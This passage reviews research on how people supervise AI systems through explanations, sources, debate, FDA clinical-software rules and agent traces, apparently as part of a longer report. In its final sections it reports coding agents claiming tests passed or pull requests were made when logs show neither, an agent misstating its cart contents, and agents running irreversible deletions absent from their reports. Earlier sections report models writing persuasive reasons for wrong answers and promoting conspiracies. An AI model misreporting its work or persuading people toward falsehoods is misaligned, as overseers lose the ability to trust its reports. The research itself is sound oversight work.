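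Some workers saw an explanation without the program's answer. Highlighting the ten words with the largest weights slightly improved their accuracy, but showing the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one made no significant difference. The gain from highlighting may have depended on the practice examples. One worker noticed that a fake example was full of "my" and "I", and looked for those words afterwards. Few people would guess that pronouns matter, so a supervisor who dismisses every input that looks irrelevant will sometimes reject good evidence.

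The gains were much larger when workers saw the program's answer.

| What workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Program's answer | 61.9% |
| Answer and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Answer and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Answer and the program's stated accuracy | 74.6% |
| Program alone | 87.0% |

The explanations seem to have worked mainly by making people more likely to agree with a program that was far better at the task than they were. Workers who saw the real highlighting followed the program's answer 78.7% of the time. When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, workers still followed it 73.4% of the time, significantly more than with no highlighting. The accuracy and agreement figures imply that workers who saw the real highlighting accepted about 79% of the program's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

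In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tabulated earlier studies of AI explanations. In every one, explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI would have done better alone. The researchers therefore set up tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that people could gain little by simply agreeing with it.

Their main experiments had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. In the review tasks, each person judged 50 reviews and learned the right answer after each one. The AI was right on 84% of them. Participants earned extra bonuses for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI. One group saw the AI's answer and confidence, and other groups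 also saw the words that LIME identified as most influential.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, those who saw the AI's confidence 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks. When one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, to show what better explanations might achieve, accuracy still did not improve significantly. However, 70% of people who saw a version with hand-picked phrases on the beer reviews rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

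The AI's confidence may explain why the explanations added so little. The researchers split the reviews at the AI's median confidence, and the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was more confident and 18 of the 25 where it was less confident. Someone who accepted the more confident answers and judged the other reviews alone, with the usual 82% accuracy, would get 89% right overall, the same as people who saw the confidence figures.

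Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive display that highlighted evidence for the AI's answer when confidence was high and evidence for both answers when it was low. People agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence reviews, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Suspecting that an answer is wrong doesn't help a supervisor much if they can't work out the right one.

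Explaining only the AI's chosen answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. But when the AI was wrong about book reviews, people who saw highlighted words did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. People working alone would have avoided most of the AI's errors on these reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

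*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a later reanalysis of one experiment on deceptive text and one on sentiment, also found that the value of explanations depends heavily on the task. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions about deceptive text. There is plenty of room to help people detect deception, since Lai and Tan's unaided workers were almost guessing. People can already tell whether a beer review is favourable, so they need less help judging sentiment.

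### Reoffending and medical images

Predicting who will reoffend is closer to the examiner's job, and explanations have not helped much there either. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), no type of explanation made people working with an AI better or worse at these predictions. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, interactive explanations did not reduce agreement with the AI's wrong predictions, but people who had them were more likely to find the AI useful.

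Even experts may not benefit from seeing which inputs influenced a prediction. A review of explanations for medical images, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without help and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a map of the image regions that had influenced the prediction raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The surgeons went through these conditions in sequence, so practice might explain even the 0.8-point gain.

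The same review describes an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual images did better than two methods of marking influential regions on how well people felt they understood the AI, how much they trusted it and how satisfied they were. The participants were not clinicians, and such a preference, like the one for hand-picked phrases in beer reviews, may not lead to better decisions.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* could not test whether explanations help people reject wrong advice, because all the diagnostic advice it used was correct. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites earlier research in which making models easier to interpret did not stop people from following bad recommendations and sometimes made them worse at noticing mistakes.

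### Splitting advice by type of input

Developers can show what each type of input suggests by itself instead of weighting every input. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. A language model assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the written specifications, and once from both. Everyone saw the assessment based on both, and half also saw the other two.

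The researchers chose cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. Disagreement between them was therefore no sign that the verdict was wrong, and an ideal supervisor would have ignored whether they agreed.

People who saw the separate assessments accepted right verdicts more often (74.7% of the time instead of 69.8%) but overrode wrong verdicts less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). Signal detection measures show that they were more willing to accept verdicts (the criterion moved from −0.36 to −0.51) but no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones (sensitivity, d', went from 0.31 to 0.30).

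The whole change came from cars on which the assessments agreed. For these cars, showing people the agreement reduced how often they overrode wrong verdicts, from 37.5% to 25%. When the assessments conflicted, showing the conflict made almost no difference.

People seem to have treated agreement between the two assessments as confirmation, although both came from the same model and could easily share its mistakes. The experiment is weaker evidence that people would ignore a useful warning, because conflict between the assessments didn't predict errors and participants never learned the right answers. Supervisors might learn to use conflict if it did predict errors and they had a chance to discover this.

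### The pooled evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.2 is a difference of 2 points.

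Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations hardly affected either comparison. Compared with the better of the two alone, the average was −0.25 in the 142 results where the AI's output came with an explanation and −0.21 in the 228 where it did not. Compared with people alone, the average was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. They suggested that researchers spend less time on explanations and more on how to divide the work between people and AI.

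This null result fits the experiments on reviews, but it can't show that explanations have no effect. Agreeing more with an AI tends to raise people's accuracy when the AI is more accurate than they are and lower it when the AI is less accurate, so the average across both kinds of experiment could be close to zero even if every explanation changed what people did. The result also comes mostly from comparing different experiments, which differed in much more than whether they included an explanation.

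The same researchers have since automated the process in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find papers, judge whether they qualified and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all from experiments with generative AI. People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not measure how well the AI did by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the experiments that the researchers identified as outliers.

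This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). The researchers call the finding exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so some associations would probably have appeared by chance, although a p-value of 0.002 would remain significant after a simple correction for up to 25 tests. The more serious problem is that features of experiments tend to occur together. Experiments with explanations may also use stronger models, different tasks or more motivated participants. The researchers analysed each feature separately, so they could not tell which one was responsible.

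Even if explanations caused the larger gains, people might not have become better at rejecting errors. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the supervisor got 75 right alone, 77 by obeying the uninformative warning light and 80 by accepting every answer. Accepting every answer improved on working alone by five questions instead of two, but it corrected none of the agent's errors.

The association may also have little to do with highlighted inputs or similar cases. Explanations from generative AI are usually written in sentences, which can introduce facts and arguments that a supervisor can check.

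## Written reasons and evidence that can be checked

A language model could support a parole refusal by writing that the man "shows a settled pattern of offending". It could also write that he has no job waiting for him, according to the letter on page 12 of his file. Either sentence might persuade the examiner, but only the second identifies a source to check. The examiner may read the letter and find that it is a job offer, so the model's claim is wrong.

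A persuasive reason doesn't help a supervisor tell whether a recommendation is right if the model could write an equally persuasive reason for a wrong one. Evidence that can be checked can help, because a wrong recommendation is more likely to fail the check.

### Explanations that make checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people check whether the agent's answer is correct. Checking an answer is different from learning how the agent reached it.

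They compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may take a very long search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once. Some factual questions are similar. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm is enough to confirm the answer in seconds.

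How much an explanation helps depends on the exact question. If the question is whether a maze has a way out, a route that reaches an exit proves that it does, but a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that it doesn't. One valid route also can't show which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would help with that question, though they did not test this.

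Even a very inaccurate agent can be useful if its answers are easy to verify. In one example, a person sorting images into 1,000 classes is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and sort the other images alone, which makes them right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases.

Fok and Weld also tabulate 29 earlier results. In the five where they judged that the explanation enabled verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also did better than either alone when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. For example, they classified written arguments about law school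 logic questions as unverifiable, although a careful reader can test a logical argument.

Forecasts are hard to check. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications that get the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. No explanation based on the applications could have distinguished the two borrowers. The examiner has the same problem, because nobody can check at the hearing whether a man will reoffend.

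The examiner can still check the facts behind the forecast. Suppose 40% of men with this record reoffend, a quarter of them have a job waiting, and only 15% of those with a job reoffend. The rate among those without a job is then 48%. If the model's written reasons include that the man has no job, and the examiner learns by phone that he has one, the estimated chance that he will reoffend falls from 48% to 15%. That is enough to change the decision of an examiner who needs to be 80% sure that a man won't reoffend before releasing him. But about one in seven men with this record and a job will still reoffend, and the call doesn't help the examiner identify them.

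### How language models write reasons and citations

A language model generates its reasons as text, the same way it generates its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that models give reasons by default because people prefer detailed responses and developers train models on people's preferences. The reasons support the answer but may not describe how the model reached it. Fok and Weld think this matters little for a single decision, since a supervisor can check a proof without knowing how anyone came up with it. It is a bigger problem for someone trying to predict what the agent will do next.

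Models can write fluent reasons for wrong answers on request. To prepare an experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why each of 12 wrong answers was correct. The responses resembled the ones it gave when they just asked the question, and only three of the 12 contradicted themselves.

Such reasons can also change people's minds. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguments against the conspiracies were not consistently more effective than arguments for them. People rated a model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. However, arguments against a conspiracy produced large changes of belief more often, and later corrections could undo the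 effect of arguments for it.

A model can also write citations from memory, and it sometimes invents them. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim it had to judge, which raised its accuracy from 59.5% to 78%. For most claims, the paragraphs included every sentence needed to judge them, but the model still got about a fifth of those claims wrong. A wrong answer can therefore come with a real, relevant source, and a supervisor who only confirms that the source exists won't notice the error.

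### What people do with explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately on 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and nobody learned which answers were right. The last column below averages accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

| What people saw | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
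|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People often followed wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources led them to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what a supervisor needs. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in wrong answers followed.

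Most people benefited little from the sources because they didn't read them; 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they opened a source, 24% if they ignored the links and 19.5% if there were no links. By these figures, only a little over half of the improvement came from cases where someone opened a source. Fok and Weld's account does not easily explain the rest, though people who click may differ from people who don't. Even those who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were generally accurate.

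Asking the model follow-up questions didn't help much either. In a preliminary study, 16 people questioned ChatGPT freely, then repeated the same tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

A supervisor can look for contradictions in an explanation without opening any source. One of Theta's explanations claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put the two populations at about 213 million and 430 million, which makes the share about half. In this small set, explanations contradicted themselves for three of the 12 wrong answers and for none of the right ones. Checking for contradictions would therefore have flagged no right answers but missed nine wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the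 explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent, though the three questions with contradictions may have differed from the others in other ways.

Explanations save time. Si and colleagues had 80 people judge claims that other people had written to fool readers. Those who saw GPT-3.5's explanation were right 74% of the time and took about one minute per claim. Those who saw Wikipedia passages instead were right 73% of the time and took two and a half minutes. The two groups made very different kinds of mistakes.

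| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than those who had no help. Reading the passages with the explanation took as long as reading the passages alone and didn't significantly reduce these errors, though with 16 people per group the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but Kim and colleagues found that people also tended to follow wrong explanations from GPT-4o.

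In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence much easier to reach. They had 208 online workers each assess eight of a language model's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Workers could open two evidence documents with a click on the same screen, and they had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which described where the documents agreed or conflicted with each other or with the claim. A third group saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage.

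This time nearly everyone looked at the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure, but it affected how much people read. Without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

These results are encouraging, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment couldn't measure how much it helped. People could also avoid a wrong verdict by choosing more research, which had almost no downside for them but would have a larger one for a supervisor with a queue of cases. Some participants also treated statistics as a sign that a document was credible, even though the researchers had hidden where the documents came from, so evidence, like an explanation, can persuade people who haven't tested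 it.

The questionnaire findings mentioned earlier from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also come from this study, which the doctoral thesis reprints. Self-reported reliance had a weak positive correlation with use of the explanations (0.26) and a weak negative correlation with use of the evidence (−0.29). It is unclear whether reading the evidence lowers trust or whether distrust leads people to read it. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

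The reported correlations between self-reported reliance and following the AI's advice also conflict. The correlation was 0.425 across all participants but negative within each of the three groups (−0.17 to −0.35). That could happen if the groups had very different averages, but their averages were similar, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. If the researchers scored the questionnaire incorrectly, the findings about evidence and explanations could also change direction.

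### Reasons against the recommendation

An agent can also give the arguments against its own recommendation. When Si and colleagues showed people explanations for and against each claim instead of a one-sided explanation, accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims GPT-3.5 had misjudged but fell from 87% to 73% on those it had judged correctly. Since the model was right about 78% of the claims, these figures imply that overall accuracy fell to about 69%.

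In their comments, people most often said they weighed the strength of the two sides. In about a quarter of the comments, they noted that both sides reached the same answer, because the model had failed to argue for the other answer. That failure was a useful clue, but a model better at defending falsehoods would not provide it.

A developer could instead have a second model criticise the recommendation, but a model told to find faults may find some in everything. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and the critic objects to 90% of its wrong recommendations and 70% of its right ones. After an objection, the recommendation is still 76% likely to be right, so the supervisor has learned very little. Suppose the supervisor can also check the objections, and confirms a serious one for 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones. A recommendation with a confirmed objection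 is only 25% likely to be right. The critic is useful here mainly because it shows the supervisor what to check.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three short arguments, and each human judge chose between two statements before and after reading one debate. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

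The gain is substantial, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time on two-choice questions. The percentages suggest that there were 92 judges. If so, the interval around 57.6% runs from 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions the models had not debated. Accuracy on these rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data don't support that claim.

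Prior beliefs can limit how much debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% among sceptics, who were more likely to start out wrong.

Debate between models has worked best when the debaters could read something the judge could not. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, describes one such experiment, in which human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. The original paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive. A supervisor who hears from only one model therefore has reason to worry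 when that model gets better at arguing.

According to Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier research, debate does not reliably beat the judge answering unaided when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. It helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carro and colleagues also note that debaters trained to win over a model judge have learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses. Human judges may have weaknesses too. The preregistered experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether jargon, fallacies, anchoring and length sway them.

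A parole forecast does not meet these conditions well. Neither debater knows whether the man will reoffend, so a debate can at most bring out facts that the examiner has missed, such as the letter on page 12.

### The American standard for clinical software

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act so that some decision software does not count as a medical device. Among other conditions in section 520(o)(1)(E), the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations (Hardian Health, *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*), so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat an individual patient. Developers can still sell software that fails this test, but Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that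 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then regulates it as a device.

The agency interprets the test in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from 6 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt and an article in the National Law Review, the software or its labelling should supply:

- the intended use
- the patients it is meant for
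- the inputs it needs
- a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm
- relevant information about the individual patient, including what is known and unknown

Only the last of the five items can differ between patients, so only it can help a doctor tell which recommendations are right. If software recommends against an antibiotic and displays a laboratory result showing that the patient's infection resists it, the doctor can check the recommendation immediately. But software that predicts a patient will deteriorate tomorrow could supply all five items and still leave the doctor unable to verify the prediction. Reviewing the basis for a recommendation is therefore a weaker standard than verification in Fok and Weld's sense. The statutory wording also concerns what the software is intended to do, and does not itself require evidence that doctors catch its errors.

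The guidance recognises that checking takes time. Another National Law Review article reports that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. Software for time-critical decisions may fail the test even if its reasons are good, though Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined "time-critical". When Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source, they took about two minutes per trivia question, which is longer than the one minute the Patriot crew had.

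## Plans and records of what the agent did

An agent that compares prices or edits a program can take dozens of steps before it answers, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result, so its work takes longer to check than a single answer. The supervisor may see the agent's plan, a log of its actions, screenshots, its stated reasoning and a final summary. The supervisor may also see the assumptions the agent made and what it looked for but did not find. Researchers call such a record of plans, actions and reasoning a *trace*.

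### From request to answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how people check traces. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which a language model operates a web browser and runs code. One request was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if they visited four times in a year.

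A sensible plan is to find the prices of day tickets and passes, multiply the cost of one visit by four, and subtract. Magentic-UI shows its plan at the start so the user can edit it. As it works, it describes each action in a line of text, groups the actions under short summaries, and saves screenshots of the browser. It ends with an answer and a summary.

The plan leaves out several choices that the agent has to make. The aquarium's prices vary from day to day, so the agent has to pick a date. Washington residents pay a different price, but only if they tick a box. The agent may also fail to find the price of a child's ticket and estimate it instead.

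Some invented prices illustrate how much these choices matter. Suppose the family's passes cost $360 in total and the 2-year-old gets in free.

| What the agent assumes | Adult ticket | Child ticket | Four visits | Saving from passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend visits, not Washington residents | $40 | $30 | $440 | $80 |
| The same, but with a guessed child price | $40 | $20 | $400 | $40 |
| Weekday visits, not Washington residents | $34 | $24 | $368 | $8 |
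| Weekend visits, Washington residents | $30 | $22 | $328 | −$32 |

A supervisor who checked only the arithmetic would find it right in every row and miss that a Washington family visiting at weekends would lose $32 by buying the passes.

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran this task and two others. Ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer, even though the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

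Three participants noticed that prices varied by day. One wanted a calculation based on the average price, one on the highest price, and one on weekend prices only. The question has no single right answer until the supervisor decides which prices to use, and a list of assumptions helps the supervisor see that there is a choice to make.

### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

Participants found the full trace wordy and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand for the second study. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used these displays to judge answers from tasks the agent had already finished.

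The *flowchart* linked the agent's main actions in order. The *citation* display explained the answer in a short text with links to annotated screenshots. The *specification* listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had apparently met. It then listed the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, a requirement might be that the total covers two adults, and an assumption might be that they live outside Washington.

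| Display | Accuracy when the answer was wrong | Accuracy when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is suggestive at best. The percentages for wrong answers come from 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display also had its own three tasks, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to find. The scoring also differed between displays. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers counted this as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

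People who saw the list of requirements also went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for citations. The extra reading may have exposed some of the errors. Participants ranked the full trace last overall, but those asked about checking ranked it first for that purpose.

In the third study, the researchers put the list of requirements and assumptions next to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

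| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The new display seems to have helped people find errors faster, although the interval is also consistent with no difference. It barely changed accuracy, and it made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

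The reported averages also imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace but accepted with the new display. The new display saved some time but did not help people find more errors. Participants could use a browser and sometimes did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit that busier users would get.

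The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if it was not. A participant could easily mistake a green tick for the result of an independent check. One person accepted an answer after noting that the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

People who accepted wrong answers often defended them by pointing to the agent's process. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". That may well be true, but an agent that guesses the child's price goes through the same steps as one that finds it, so a flowchart with a box for "work out the cost of four visits" looks the same in both cases.

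Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and its process looks reasonable for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. A reasonable-looking process then raises the chance that an answer is right only to 82%. Now suppose the agent lists its assumptions, and the list includes a guessed figure for 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. An answer with a guessed figure is only 40% likely to be right, so the supervisor knows which answers to check and which figure to look up.

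An overview can still reveal a missing step. In one task, the agent had to find hikes recommended by people with children, and a participant noticed that it had never checked whether the reviewers had children. But many errors occur within steps the agent was right to include, and a summary short enough to read easily tends to omit those errors.

Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check. Many confirmed the sums or compared the text with the screenshots but missed a mistake elsewhere. In the aquarium task, that would mean confirming that 4 × $100 is $400 without noticing that the $100 includes an invented ticket price.

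A trace shows the path the agent took, so it reveals little about the websites the agent never opened. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. The final display helped a little by using different marks for requirements that the evidence contradicted and requirements for which the agent had found no evidence. In a trace of a search for aquarium prices, "Child's price not found, $20 assumed" would be one of the most useful lines, but an agent that lists only successful steps would omit it.

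### Judging a plan before the work begins

A supervisor might prevent some errors by reviewing the plan before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants, who used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Three of the assistant's plans were good and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action as the assistant worked, and others could do both or neither.

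Participants couldn't tell the good plans from the flawed ones. The results for those who couldn't edit the plans imply that, on average, 87% trusted the good plans and 87% trusted the flawed ones. The flawed plans looked plausible because they were well organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One plan for exchanging currency put two transactions into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step and skipped the other. The task failed every time for participants who couldn't edit the plan, and about nine times in ten for those who could.

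Editing also made good plans worse. The experts' average rating of the three good plans fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the task and group. On an alarm-setting task, the rate of correct results fell from about 92% to about 78%.

An agent can fail even with a good plan. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. With the original plan, it got the trip right 6% of the time when it worked alone and 23% of the time when participants could approve or correct each action. Across all tasks, about a third of the runs with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

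The plan for the credit card payment, by contrast, was flawed, but the agent working alone still completed the task correctly 78% of the time. He and colleagues asked participants whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, then scored their answers against the experts' rating of the plan. Someone who trusted the credit card plan was therefore marked wrong, even though the agent usually got the outcome right. The experiment is good evidence that people can't recognise a flawed plan, but weaker evidence of how well they predict results.

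Experts may get more from a plan because they can compare it with what they would do themselves. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to think aloud as they watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated aircraft. Hawk followed rules, and Falcon calculated the best plans for many aircraft together. Neither was a language model. For any chosen aircraft, the display marked the *relevant aircraft*, which are the others that limit where it can safely and efficiently go. Falcon's display also drew the planned routes.

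Hawk marked the aircraft it considered relevant, so the controllers could disagree with specific judgments. It had marked one aircraft because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers pointed out that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They valued Falcon's complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret".

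The controllers did not always trust an agent they understood. They judged it by professional standards, so an agent that was safe and easy to follow could still lose their trust by controlling traffic clumsily. These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues don't report how many controllers took part, and they didn't measure whether the display helped anyone reject bad instructions.

### What the system records and what the agent writes

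Some parts of a trace come from the software that runs the agent, which can log each command and save screenshots regardless of what the language model writes. The model writes the plan, the stated reasoning and the final summary. In the Microsoft study, one participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The agent wrote that three items were in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

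In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers had used coding agents. They compared the software's log of 355,942 *tool calls* (requests by the model to read a file, run a command or use some other program) with the plans the agents wrote along the way and their final reports.

On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the logged actions. A language model that saw only the report and tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log scored about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But much of the omission follows from how short the reports were. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so such a report could cover no more than 7% of the log. Even a claim that the agent had edited 39 files could match only one action.

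Which actions a report omits matters more than how many. A developer seldom needs to know that the agent read a file. But the log also contained 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as deleting whole folders. These made up only 0.3% of the actions, and an interface could display them directly from the log, whether or not the agent's report mentions them.

Some reports also included claims that the log did not support. One claim was that all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched through the test files and never run the tests. Another was that the agent had created a pull request (a proposal to add changes to a shared program), but the log contained no command that would do so. A developer can find such errors by checking the log for an action that would support the claim. But even if the log shows that the tests ran and passed, they may not have tested the right thing.

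It is unclear how common unsupported claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to check claims that simple rules couldn't match to the log, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, but they found support for only 36. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims were unsupported. A developer who uses a similar model to check an agent's report could be misled in the same way.

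Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. This suggests that a report may be least reliable as a record of what the agent did when the agent has improvised most. However, part of this pattern results from how the measures are defined. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, any sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log.

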